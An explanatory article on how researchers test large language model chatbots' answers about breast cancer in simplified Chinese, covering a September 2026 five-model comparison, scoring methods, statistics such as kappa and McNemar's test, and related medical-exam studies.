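# Five chatbots compared on breast cancer information in simplified Chinese

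## What people ask chatbots about breast cancer and how answers are scored

In breast cancer, breast cells grow out of control and form tumours. Many people now take health questions to chatbots, which are built on large language models (LLMs), systems trained on large amounts of text to write answers to prompts. In September 2026, researchers reported a comparison of five LLMs on breast cancer questions in simplified Chinese, the standard written form in mainland China. The models did well on standardized knowledge, but they differed in text complexity and expert ratings, and none came first on every measure.

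### The disease and its vocabulary

Sung, Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Global cancer statistics 2024*, estimate that 2,434,087 women developed breast cancer in 2024 and 693,660 died of it. It is the most common cancer among women in 164 of the 186 countries they cover. In China it ranked third among women in 2024, with 375,808 new cases, behind lung cancer (472,140) and thyroid cancer (419,502), according to the Global Cancer Observatory's *China* (2026). It killed 73,030 women there that year. About 1.17 million were living with a breast cancer diagnosed in the previous five years, roughly the group with most reason to ask about treatment. All of these figures are estimates. The Chinese ones come from applying the rates of registries in parts of the country to the whole population. The Chinese ranking conflicts with the common statement in the research literature that breast cancer is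 the most frequent cancer in Chinese women.

Tests of chatbots on breast cancer use a few recurring medical terms, most of which WHO's *Breast cancer* (2026) explains. *Stage* describes how far the cancer has spread. In stage I the tumour is small and mostly still within the breast, and in stages II and III it is usually larger or has reached nearby lymph nodes. In stage IV the cancer has reached other organs such as the bones, liver, lungs or brain.

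Pathologists also test the tumour for receptors, molecules that pass growth signals to the cell. Tumours with *hormone receptors* (for oestrogen, progesterone or both) usually respond to drugs that block or lower these hormones, such as tamoxifen. Patients take these drugs as tablets for years, which cuts the chance of the cancer coming back by nearly half. Some tumours make too much of another receptor, *HER2*, and respond to targeted drugs such as trastuzumab, which doctors combine with chemotherapy. A tumour with none of the three receptors is called "triple negative" and tends to be more aggressive.

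Surgeons remove either the tumour alone (lumpectomy) or the whole breast (mastectomy). They used to remove all the lymph nodes under the arm too, but now prefer to take only a few for testing because this causes fewer complications. Drug treatment is called *neoadjuvant* before surgery and *adjuvant* after it. Some patients also need radiotherapy to destroy cancer cells that the surgeon could not see. *Follow-up* means the years of check-ups and imaging after treatment.

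Professional societies publish *treatment guidelines*, which set out which of these treatments are recommended for each type and stage of breast cancer, and in what order. The four that matter most here come from the Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology (CSCO), the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. In difficult cases, a multidisciplinary team of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists, also called a tumour board, decides on the treatment.

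Breast cancer is a difficult subject for a chatbot. It can't answer "Do I need chemotherapy?" without knowing the cancer's stage, its receptor status and the size of the tumour, and a worried person may not include those details.

### How many people ask

China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, according to an official survey reported in Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). That was well over twice the number a year before. The 2025 figure is the most reliable available, but it covers use for any purpose.

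Figures for health questions are much less reliable, and the one journalists quote most has little support. 第一财经's *每天2000多万人在豆包上“看病”，大厂们的医疗Chatbots靠什么赢？* (2026) reports that Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, handles more than 20 million health consultations a day. The number comes from Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the competing AI company Baichuan, not from ByteDance. 凤凰网's *医生，豆包说你诊断错了* (2026), a news feature on patients who trust Doubao over their doctors, traces it to a June 2026 podcast in which Wang said 20 to 30 million, and adds that nobody has published an exact official figure.

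Both outlets compare the chatbot's consultations with visits to all of China's hospitals, which 凤凰网 puts at about 12.7 million a day in 2025. The comparison makes the chatbot's figure look more impressive than it is, because a consultation may be one line about a headache, and one person may start several in an evening. The headline in 第一财经 misreports the consultations as 20 million people. Still, the order of magnitude is believable, since it would mean one health question a day for every thirty users of generative AI in the country.

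Other companies' numbers point the same way:

| Service | Reported health use | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 20 million or more consultations a day | The founder of a rival company, mid-2026 |
| Afu (Ant Group) | Over 10 million consultations a day | Press report, January 2026 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Several million consultations a day | Hearsay from another competitor, August 2026 |
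| ChatGPT (OpenAI), worldwide | Over 300 million health queries a week | OpenAI, July 2026 |

Afu is also available through local clinics, and over 5 million residents had used that service by mid-August 2026, according to Xinhua's report on AI in community health care, *스마트폰으로 만나는 AI 홈닥터...中 공중보건에 스며든 디지털 기술* (2026). In a 2024 poll of 2,428 American adults, cited in *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, 17% said they used chatbots for health information at least once a month.

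None of these figures separates out breast cancer, so the number of breast cancer questions that Chinese chatbots receive is unknown. In *先问AI、再看医生" AI问诊渐热 催生医疗新考题* (吴, 2026), a newspaper article whose title begins "Ask AI first, then see the doctor", the Beijing ear specialist Chen Biao says patients use chatbots before an appointment to find out which disease their symptoms might mean, which department to register with, how to choose a doctor, and roughly what treatment would involve. Young and middle-aged people ask most, Chen says, and older patients increasingly do too. Very anxious patients, and those with rare diseases that doctors have not been able to explain, are especially likely to bring the chatbot's answer to the appointment. Liu Yuanli, a professor of health policy at Peking Union Medical College, says chatbots save patients time and money where good doctors are scarce.

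People seem to use chatbots more after a diagnosis. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* reports interviews with 20 people, 12 of whom had breast cancer. Fourteen had started using AI before they fell ill, and 12 used it more afterwards. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this is among patients in general, but they suggest that some of the people asking already have a pathology report and ask harder questions than "what does a lump mean?"

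### The chatbots

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, tested eleven chatbots in English and simplified Chinese, and their list covers most of the names that appear in this literature. Seven are Chinese:

- Doubao is ByteDance's general assistant.
- DeepSeek carries the name of the company that develops it, and many Chinese hospitals have tried it out in clinical work.
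- Qwen is the model family of the e-commerce group Alibaba.
- Kimi comes from the start-up Moonshot AI.
- Hunyuan belongs to Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat.
- ERNIE is the model of Baidu, the search company.
- ChatGLM comes from Zhipu AI.

The other four are American: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok.

All eleven are general-purpose products, whereas Ant Group built Afu only for health. Afu runs on a medical model called LingSante, and Yicai Global's *Ant’s AI Health Management App to Offer Medical Suggestions via Videos* describes a function, new in November 2026, that lets users show the app a symptom over live video. Zhang Chao, founder of the medical AI company Zuoshou Yisheng, does not expect a specialist product to win this market. He told 第一财经 that people ask health questions in the apps they already use, and that for 80 to 90% of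 ordinary health questions the specialist's answer is not much better. This is one competitor's estimate, and Afu's own traffic is some evidence against his first claim.

The models named in a published test are likely to be old. Wu and colleagues collected the chatbots' answers in May 2025 and published in September 2026, by which time the companies had replaced most of the versions tested. A ranking of chatbots therefore goes out of date sooner than the method used to produce it.

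### Three kinds of test

A *knowledge question*, such as "Which receptor does trastuzumab target?", has an agreed correct answer (in this case, HER2). Wu and colleagues used 150 yes-or-no questions of the kind the public asks, such as whether cranberries prevent urinary tract infections, and marked each reply right or wrong. "I do not know" counted as wrong. This kind of marking is quick and leaves little to opinion, but guessing earns half the marks on yes-or-no questions, and good models get similarly high scores. Most of the eleven models scored above 90%, which the researchers say makes it hard to tell them apart.

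A *clinical case* describes a patient, and the model must give a diagnosis, a plan or advice. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning*, took the records of 213 patients at a hospital in Inner Mongolia, removed the names, and asked two chatbots in Chinese to act as an oncologist and specify drugs, doses, cycles, surgery and radiotherapy. Researchers can score such plans by asking experts how good they are, or by measuring *concordance*, the share of cases in which the model recommends what the real doctors or a tumour board decided. These two methods can give different results. A plan can follow the guidelines exactly and still differ from the hospital's, perhaps because the patient could not afford the recommended drug.

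A *patient concern* is a question of the kind patients ask, such as "Will the cancer come back?", whose answer has no single correct wording. Experts usually rate each answer on several qualities, such as accuracy, completeness (how much of what the person needs to know is there) and readability. Researchers can also calculate readability with a formula based on the answer's words and sentences. This kind of test is the closest to how people use chatbots at home, but its results also depend the most on who rates the answers.

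The September 2026 comparison of five models used all three, with 90 knowledge questions, 10 clinical cases and 20 patient concerns.

In any kind of test, a chatbot may also answer the same question differently on another day. Wu and colleagues opened a new chat for each question so that earlier questions could not influence the reply, but they asked each question only once per condition. Li and colleagues gave the models every case again after seven days.

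### Scales and blinding

Experts mostly score answers on a *Likert scale*, a rating scale with ordered steps, often 1 to 5. The steps need definitions because raters can otherwise give the same answer different scores. Li and colleagues defined a 5 as a plan fully consistent with clinical judgment, a 4 as mostly consistent, a 3 as basically feasible, a 2 as showing obvious deviations and a 1 as infeasible. Wu and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 10. On their scale for comprehensiveness, an answer with no explanation gets 1 to 3, and one that explains something but leaves out key context gets 4 to 6. Using the same number of steps doesn't make scores from different studies comparable, because the steps may be defined differently.

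The steps are in order but not necessarily equally far apart. The difference between "infeasible" and "obvious deviations" may matter far more to a patient than the difference between 4 and 5, but an average treats the steps as equal. A chatbot that scores 5, 5, 5 and 1 has the same mean as one that scores 4 every time, even though the first has given someone an unusable plan. Some researchers still compare means, as Li and colleagues do, while others use tests based only on the order of the scores.

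*Blinding* means that raters do not know which model or doctor produced an answer. Without it, a rater who admires DeepSeek or distrusts chatbots may let that opinion affect the score. Li and colleagues removed the labels from each patient's three plans (two by chatbots, one by the hospital's oncologist), gave them random numbers and showed them in random order. Blinding is rarely perfect. Wu and colleagues concede that some models have a recognizable style, though they think 6,600 responses were too many for the raters to keep track of. Telling a chatbot's plan from a busy doctor's notes is probably easier than telling two chatbots apart.

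### Whether the raters agree

*Inter-rater agreement* measures how closely different experts' scores for the same answers match. If it is low, a difference between two chatbots may only reflect who happened to be scoring. Suppose two raters score four answers from 1 to 5:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Rater B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

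They give the same score three times out of four, which is 75% agreement. Some of that would happen by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each score. Both give a 5 a quarter of the time, so they would agree on 5 by chance in 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of cases. The chance is 2/4 × 1/4 = 2/16 for a 4, 1/16 for a 2, and zero for a 3, which A never uses. The total is 4/16, or 0.25, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wu and colleagues call anything above 0.75 excellent and report more than 0.80 for their right-or-wrong marks.

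Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally. If B had scored answer 3 as 1 instead of 3, kappa would still be 0.67, even though the raters would disagree much more about the answer's quality. *Weighted kappa* is better for Likert scales because it accounts for the size of each disagreement. If each step of difference counts equally, weighted kappa is 0.80 for the scores in the table and would drop to 0.54 if B's 3 became a 1.

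Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is good, as is now common with chatbots. Suppose two raters mark 20 answers and each finds one wrong answer, but not the same one. They agree on 18 of 20, or 90%, but kappa is slightly below zero because two people who approve of almost everything would agree about that often by chance. A low kappa alongside high scores means the raters disagreed about which answers were bad, though it doesn't prove that they rated carelessly. The disagreement is still important because the bad answers are the ones that matter to patients.

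Studies also need a rule for settling disagreements between raters. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the two raters discussed every discrepancy until they agreed. Li and colleagues convened their three experts only when two scores differed by more than 2 points, so both scores stood if one expert rated a plan fully consistent with clinical judgment and another rated it merely feasible.

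## The September 2026 comparison of five chatbots

News-Medical, a health news website, reported the comparison on 10 September 2026. If the researchers put each of the 120 questions, cases and concerns to each of the five LLMs once, they received 600 answers.

The summary at the head of the news report gives the overall result without scores. It doesn't identify the five models or their versions. It also omits who did the study, when they tested the models, where the questions came from, how they worded the prompts, who the expert raters were, which statistical tests they used and what they saw as the study's limitations. Some of these details could change what the result means. Without the models' names, the result doesn't directly help someone choose between Doubao and DeepSeek.

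### Results by measure

All five models did well on the knowledge questions, as most chatbots did in the study by Wu and colleagues.

The models differed in *linguistic complexity*, which researchers calculate from the text itself. Complexity can differ greatly even between answers of similar quality. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* compares 36 answers from each of six chatbots about a disease in which bone tissue in the hip dies. Claude's sentences were 50% longer than DeepSeek's, but both models had a median overall quality score of 5 out of 5. Doubao's sentences were nearly three times as long as DeepSeek's, and its median score was 4.

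The experts' ratings also differed between the models. The experts rated completeness, readability, helpfulness, correctness and safety, but the summary doesn't give the differences for each scale. These qualities overlap, but an answer can do well on one and badly on another. "Most breast lumps are harmless" is correct, but it is unsafe if the answer stops there and the woman never has the lump examined. "Your doctors will discuss this with you" is correct and safe but helps very little. An account of every drug a patient might be given is complete but probably hard to read.

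No model came first on every measure. The same was true in a very similar test on pectus excavatum (a sunken breastbone) in children. In *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*, ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi answered 30 common questions in simplified Chinese, and surgeons from three institutions scored the answers on a six-point scale. Claude had the highest average scores for accuracy (5.39) and completeness (5.22), DeepSeek had the highest for relevance (5.42), and Qwen's answers were the hardest to read. All five models averaged above 4.9 on all three expert scales, so their answers were mostly good and differed only slightly. The breast cancer study may not have tested the same five models.

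### How old the tested versions may be

The long delay between testing and publication in the study by Wu and colleagues is not unusual. For example, Yilmaz Bozok, Acar and colleagues put breast cancer questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 13 August 2025. Their paper, *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions*, came out thirteen months later, on 16 September 2026, within a week of the News-Medical report.

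Some tests use even older models. In July 2026, *Beijing Daily* (2026) reported in *首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成* on a trial of five models' diagnostic ability, led by Beijing Friendship Hospital. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the newest of which dates from January 2025. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* covers much newer models (ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro), so a long delay isn't inevitable.

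Whichever versions the breast cancer researchers used, stronger ones were available by December 2026. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and both models came out after the News-Medical report. Newer versions would probably do at least as well on the knowledge questions, but they wouldn't necessarily write more simply.

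### What 90 questions can resolve

Suppose a model gets 81 of the 90 knowledge questions right, a score of 90%. The 90 questions stand in for the thousands that somebody could have asked about breast cancer, and a different 90 would have given a somewhat different score. The *standard error* measures this variation. With p for the share of right answers and n for the number of questions, it is:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 90) = 0.032

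In large samples, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which gives a range of 84% to 96% for 81 right out of 90. This method works badly near 100%. A model with 90 right out of 90 would have a standard error of zero, implying that it would never get a question wrong. A better formula, the *Wilson interval*, gives about 82% to 95% for 81 right and 96% to 100% for a perfect score. Narrowing the range to about three percentage points either side of 90% would take some 380 questions.

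The interval of 82% to 95% accounts only for chance in which questions were selected. The formula would give the same interval if the researchers took most of their questions from one textbook chapter or left out radiotherapy.

Now suppose a second model, B, gets 75 right, or 83%. Its interval runs from 74% to 90% and overlaps with that of the first model, A, which looks like a tie. But overlapping intervals are a poor way to compare two models that answered the same questions. What matters is how they did question by question, and here the same two totals can arise in very different ways:

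| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern | 75 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Second pattern | 69 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0.24 |

The p-values come from the exact form of *McNemar's test*, a paired test that uses only the questions on which the models differ. If A and B were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any one of those questions. In the first pattern A wins all six, and the probability that either model would win all six by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. In the second pattern A wins twelve and B six, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A standard test that ignores the pairing gives 0.19 for both patterns. Readers therefore can't tell from published totals alone whether one model beat another, and need either the paired result or the answers themselves.

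Five models make ten pairs to compare. If all five were equally good and the ten tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The tests share models, so the real figure is lower, but it's still well above 5%. Under *Holm's method*, a common correction, no difference counts as significant unless the smallest of the ten p-values is at most 0.05/10, or 0.005. Winning six to nil is then no longer enough, and eight to nil gives 0.008, so one model would have to beat another by at least nine to nil.

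On a 90-question test, a difference of nine questions is ten percentage points. If all five models scored between 88% and 96%, this test could not distinguish any two of them, even if one really was better. The 90 questions may therefore show little more than that the models "did well on standardized knowledge".

Other studies have even less data. *Assessing the Accuracy and Readability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses* tested four chatbots on 25 questions about oesophageal cancer. DeepSeek answered 22 accurately (88%) and ChatGPT 18 (72%), but the Wilson intervals overlap, at 70% to 96% and 52% to 86%. In the study's own comparison of accuracy scores, DeepSeek scored significantly higher than Kimi and Gemini, and ChatGPT scored significantly higher than Gemini. The significant differences do not include the one between DeepSeek and ChatGPT.

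### Ten cases and twenty concerns

The study had far fewer clinical cases and patient concerns than knowledge questions. If experts marked each case as acceptable or not, a model with nine acceptable answers out of ten would have a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 98%.

Ratings on a scale contain more information than right-or-wrong marks. If the gap between two models' scores varies across patient concerns with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average gap has a margin of error of about ±0.28 points over 20 concerns and ±0.43 over ten. Many published rankings are decided by differences of around 0.1 points on a five-point scale, which would be well within either margin.

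Researchers can compare such ratings with rank-based tests. *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education* used the Friedman test, which ranks the five models on each question and checks whether some rank better overall than chance would explain. The researchers then compared the models in pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score differences across questions by size and checks whether the larger ones favour the same model. They applied Holm's correction to the results. These methods are reasonable for five models that answer the same questions, but it is unknown whether the breast cancer researchers used them.

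More raters would make each score steadier, but the comparison would still cover only 20 concerns. Asking each question several times has the same limit. *Beyond accuracy*, a comparison of ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 on care after childbirth, has 90 pairs of answers in Chinese, but they come from 30 questions that each model answered three times. A model that gets a question wrong the first time will often get it wrong again. If the correlation between repeated answers' scores were 0.8, the 90 pairs would give about as much information as 35 independent pairs (90 divided by 1 + 2 × 0.8). The repeats do show how much a model's answers vary.

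Small question sets are least informative about safety, where the worry is a rare but serious mistake. A model that gives unsafe answers 14% of the time would still answer all 20 concerns safely about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 20 safe answers rule out only rates above about 14%. Even a 1% rate would affect many people, because chatbots receive millions of health questions a day. Ruling out rates above 1% by the same standard would take about 300 answers, all of them safe.

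### Why there may be no overall winner

The lack of an overall winner is weak evidence that the five models have different strengths. The study had at least seven measures, counting knowledge, linguistic complexity and the five expert scales. If one model really were the best on all seven, with an 80% chance of coming first on each in a test of this size, it would come first on all of them only 21% of the time (0.8⁷), assuming the measures were independent. Experts who like an answer tend to rate it highly on several scales at once, which would raise that figure, but the best model could still easily miss first place on at least one measure.

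Where the strengths do differ, somebody has to decide how much each quality counts. Take two invented models:

| | Completeness | Readability | Safety | Equal weights | Half the weight on completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.33 | 4.45 |
| B | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.37 | 4.33 |

With equal weights, B wins narrowly. If completeness gets half the weight and the other two measures a quarter each, A wins. A overtakes B once completeness has more than about 37% of the weight, compared with 33% under equal weighting. Counting first places instead of averaging also puts A ahead, by two to one, because the size of B's lead in readability no longer matters. None of these rules is wrong, since a patient who can't follow a long answer may care most about readability, while a nurse checking a leaflet for omissions would put completeness first.

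The equal-weights result also depends on a difference of 0.03 points, which is very unlikely to be measurable with 20 concerns. A and B are practically tied, though B would still rank first in a table sorted by average score.

*Beyond accuracy* contains a real split of this kind:

| | ChatGPT 5.5 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.00 | 3.88 |
| Completeness | 3.99 | 4.63 |
| Consistency with guidelines | 3.89 | 3.88 |
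| Safety | 4.24 | 4.48 |
| Appropriate clinical management | 3.91 | 4.40 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for guidelines. If the five scales have the same steps, the unweighted average is 4.01 for ChatGPT and 4.25 for DeepSeek. If the other four scales were weighted equally, correctness would need about 74% of the total weight for ChatGPT to score higher. So DeepSeek stays ahead under most reasonable choices of weights, unlike B in the invented example. Researchers who publish an overall ranking could easily report how much the weights would have to change to alter it.

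In an average, a high readability score can also make up for dangerous advice. *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses* (Ruíz Núñez, 2026) proposes keeping serious safety concerns out of the average and treating them as a veto.

The choice of questions can also implicitly weight a score. If 60 of the 90 knowledge questions were about screening and five about chemotherapy, a model that got every chemotherapy question wrong could still score over 90%. *Assessing the Accuracy and Readability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses* reweighted its results because its questions were unevenly spread across clinical areas. ChatGPT's accuracy on oesophageal cancer rose from 72% to 84.4%, and DeepSeek's from 88% to 88.9%. The four chatbots stayed in the same order, but the gap between the top two shrank from 16 percentage points to 4.5.

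The scoring form can also affect the results. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, median scores on DISCERN, an established questionnaire for rating the quality of written health information, ranged from 51.0 for Gemini to 64.5 for ChatGPT and Claude, on a scale of 16 to 80. On QAMAI, a form designed for rating medical AI answers, all six models had a median of 26 out of 30. The raters scored the same answers on both forms, so a researcher using only one would have reported either a clear difference or none, depending on the form.

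How people rate the answers depends on their priorities. *Evaluation of Domestic Large Language Models as Educational Tools for Cancer Patients* compares Kimi, DeepSeek and Doubao on ten questions about chemotherapy. Patients ranked Kimi first, while oncologists ranked DeepSeek first. Kimi was better at explaining things to patients, and DeepSeek was more accurate and comprehensive by professional standards. Experts rated the answers in the breast cancer study, so the ratings may not match patients' preferences.

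Doctors also disagreed with one another in the Beijing trial, where more than 400 of them scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. According to *Beijing Daily*, scores differed between senior and younger doctors and between regions. AI models also judged the answers, and they ranked a different model first than the doctors did. Li Jian, a radiologist on the research team, attributes this to the AI judges' reliance on standard answers. Li says that when a patient has chest pain, a cardiologist first checks for coronary heart disease, a lung specialist thinks of a clot in the lung, and an emergency doctor immediately orders an electrocardiogram. Each is right by the logic of their own specialty, so panels of cardiologists and lung specialists could prefer different chatbots without either being mistaken.

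## Tests of medical knowledge with set answers

When a question has one agreed answer, the marker's specialty hardly matters. But the score measures only how often a model's answer matches the key, not whether the model explains things well or points out that a question lacks important information.

Part of any score on such a test is luck. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among m options. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected score s is:

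s = k + (1 − k)/m, so k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 80% then becomes 60% on a yes-or-no test, 73% with four options and 75% with five. The formula assumes random guessing, whereas models can often rule out an option or two, but it helps compare tests with different formats.

### Why researchers use them

Marking answers against a key takes almost no work, so researchers can ask many questions. In *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Testicular Cancer Education*, four chatbots answered 250 multiple-choice questions three times each, for a total of 3,000 answers. The study had only 12 questions of the kind patients ask.

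Researchers can also give the same test to newer models. *Performance of the Artificial Intelligence large language models* used 464 questions from entrance exams for surgical training in Brazil. ChatGPT 3.5 got 55.4% right and ChatGPT 4.0 got 77.6%, while Gemini went from 51.1% to 81% between an early version and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions and the key stayed the same, so neither easier questions nor kinder raters can explain the gain. (The newer models may have seen the questions in training, a problem discussed below.)

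Tests with set answers can be marked the same way each time, but a model may give different answers when it repeats the test. Yanagita, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Not Whether to Operate but How Far?*, asked seven open-source models how extensive an operation patients with colorectal cancer needed. One of them, GPT-OSS, changed its answer in 20 of 109 cases between two runs with identical settings.

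### The Chinese radiation oncology examination

In November 2025, researchers gave four chatbots 562 practice questions for the exam that Chinese radiation oncologists take for promotion from resident to attending physician. They turned off web browsing and told the models to follow Chinese guidelines. One radiation oncologist also took the test without books. The researchers then gave the models the same questions in an English translation that two senior oncologists had prepared and checked.

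| | Chinese original | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Max | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.6% | 82.2% |
| Radiation oncologist | 81.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 76.2% |

Qwen's lead over the doctor was statistically significant (p = 0.020), but this only means Qwen would probably outscore the same doctor on more questions of this kind. Another doctor might have scored 75% or 90%. The researchers call the comparison illustrative.

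They also conclude that international models have less knowledge of Chinese practice. The two Chinese models together scored 85.8% and the two American ones 78.8%, but most of that gap comes from GPT-5. Gemini scored less than three points below DeepSeek. GPT-5 also did worse on questions that required recalling a fact (71.4%) than on those that required reasoning about a patient (81.0%), which is consistent with a lack of local knowledge. Gemini did slightly better on the recall questions.

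GPT-5's mistakes are better evidence of missing local knowledge. For example, it put head and neck tumours at under 5% of all cancers, which is right for the United States, but the answer in the Chinese key is 5–10%. The researchers classified 76 of GPT-5's 140 mistakes and attributed 49 of the 76 (64%) to differences between Chinese and foreign guidelines or statistics. They left out the other 64 because the model had given no reasons or its answer was too ambiguous to classify. The 49 are 35% of all its mistakes, but the true share could be as high as 81% if all 64 unclassified mistakes had the same cause.

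Translating the questions into English raised GPT-5's score by one percentage point, a difference well within chance. That would make sense if GPT-5 had trouble with the content of the Chinese guidelines, because translation doesn't change the answer key. DeepSeek did significantly worse in English.

The exam is useful evidence that a chatbot can be good at medicine and still follow another country's rules. Only 19 of the 562 questions were about breast cancer, so it provides very little evidence about how well chatbots answer questions on that disease.

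### Nine models and nine radiologists

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists’ Support* (2026) is much closer to the subject. It has 50 yes-or-no questions, 24 on breast imaging and 26 on diagnosis and treatment, with answers from American guidelines. Each model answered every question three times. Nine radiologists, three at each level of experience, answered once each and had 30 minutes for the whole set, or 36 seconds a question, with nothing to consult. Converted from the study's scores out of 3, the shares of right answers were:

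| | Imaging | Diagnosis and treatment | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 93% | 92% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o mini | 85% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (each) | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 88% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 76% | 94% | 85% |
| ChatGLM | 67% | 78% | 73% |
| ERNIE Bot 3.5 | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Attending physicians (over 10 years' experience) | 82% | 94% | 88% |
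| Fellows (5–10 years) | 68% | 94% | 81% |
| Residents (1–5 years) | 83% | 92% | 88% |

These models are old. The researchers queried all of them on 21 August 2024, so the low scores for ERNIE and ChatGLM say nothing about what those companies offer now. (The journal has since corrected the article, but only a grant number changed.)

ChatGPT-4o scored significantly higher than all three groups of doctors, but the test conditions favoured the models because a radiologist at work can open the guideline or ask a colleague. The scores also depend heavily on who takes part. The fellows scored low on imaging, but radiologists are unlikely to get worse after five years and then recover. With three people in a group, one weak performance can pull the average down.

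ERNIE scored 53% on imaging, about what flipping a coin would achieve. The two Claude models each scored 92% and gave the same answer to every question all three times, so each got 46 questions right every time and four wrong every time. A patient who asked one of those four questions again to check the answer would have received the same wrong answer.

The study also scored the models' "confidence", meaning how often they gave a definite yes or no without further prompting. Claude 3 Opus scored highest and ERNIE lowest. Rewarding this is questionable, because sometimes the right answer is that nobody can tell without a biopsy. The researchers concede that acknowledging uncertainty can be a sign of expertise.

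### Reasoning models and BI-RADS

Half of the standard behind those 50 questions was BI-RADS (the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). Radiologists use it to describe what they see in a breast image, say how suspicious it is and recommend what to do next. In *Reasoning vs. conventional large language models for BI-RADS educational questions answering*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used questions about BI-RADS to compare reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, with conventional models, which start answering straight away.

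The questions were the 49 "frequently asked questions" in the BI-RADS manual, in English and in the official Chinese translation. Eight models answered them in February 2025 and had to explain each answer. Three breast radiologists, who didn't know which model had written what, scored the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the manual's. A score of 2 meant the answer was factually wrong, and Tang and colleagues counted an average of 2 or less as an error.

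| | Median score | Errors in English | Errors in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o1 (reasoning) | 3.7 | 22% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 3.0 | 29% | 33% |
| Six conventional models | 2.3 to 2.7 | 35% to 47% | 45% to 49% |

Reasoning models did better as a group, with a median of 3.7 compared with 2.7, but much of the difference came from ChatGPT-o1. In Chinese, it made 6 errors, while ChatGPT-4o, OpenAI's best conventional model in the test, made 23. DeepSeek-R1 made 16 errors in Chinese and DeepSeek-V3 made 22, and in English the two differed by only three. Two reasoning models are also too few to show what reasoning does in general, since they may differ from the other six models in many ways.

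Both kinds of model did worse on questions that involved several circumstances at once. There were only eight such questions, but the drop was large, with the reasoning models' median score falling from 4.0 to 2.7. In one type of mistake, they classified swollen armpit lymph nodes without considering whether the swelling was on one side or both, or whether the patient had an infection. Trainee radiologists make similar mistakes, according to Tang and colleagues.

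ChatGPT-4o performed very differently in the two breast imaging studies. It got 97% of the yes-or-no imaging questions right in August 2024, but six months later it got 41% of the BI-RADS questions wrong in English and 47% wrong in Chinese. The questions were different, and some of Tang's may have been harder. A yes-or-no answer can also be correct even when the reasoning behind it is wrong, an error that a required explanation can reveal.

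### When only the answer is allowed

The lowest scores come from a colorectal cancer test that Chen, Tan, Wu and Kang published in *Updates in Surgery* on 9 July 2026. AJMC's *AI Chatbots Score Below 28% on Colorectal Cancer Questions* (2026) reports that six chatbots answered 137 multiple-choice questions based on the 2023 Chinese guidelines. The prompt limited each answer to the letter of an option. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 27.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.3%, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 16.1%, DeepSeek V3.2 15.3%, GPT-5.1 14.6% and Qwen3-Max 13.9%.

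These scores are surprisingly low compared with those on the radiation oncology exam. Only months earlier, the same versions of Qwen and DeepSeek correctly answered 94% and 93% of that exam's questions on digestive tumours, and that exam was also based on Chinese practice. The models could give their reasons in that exam, so the ban on explanations in this test may explain the gap of nearly 80 percentage points.

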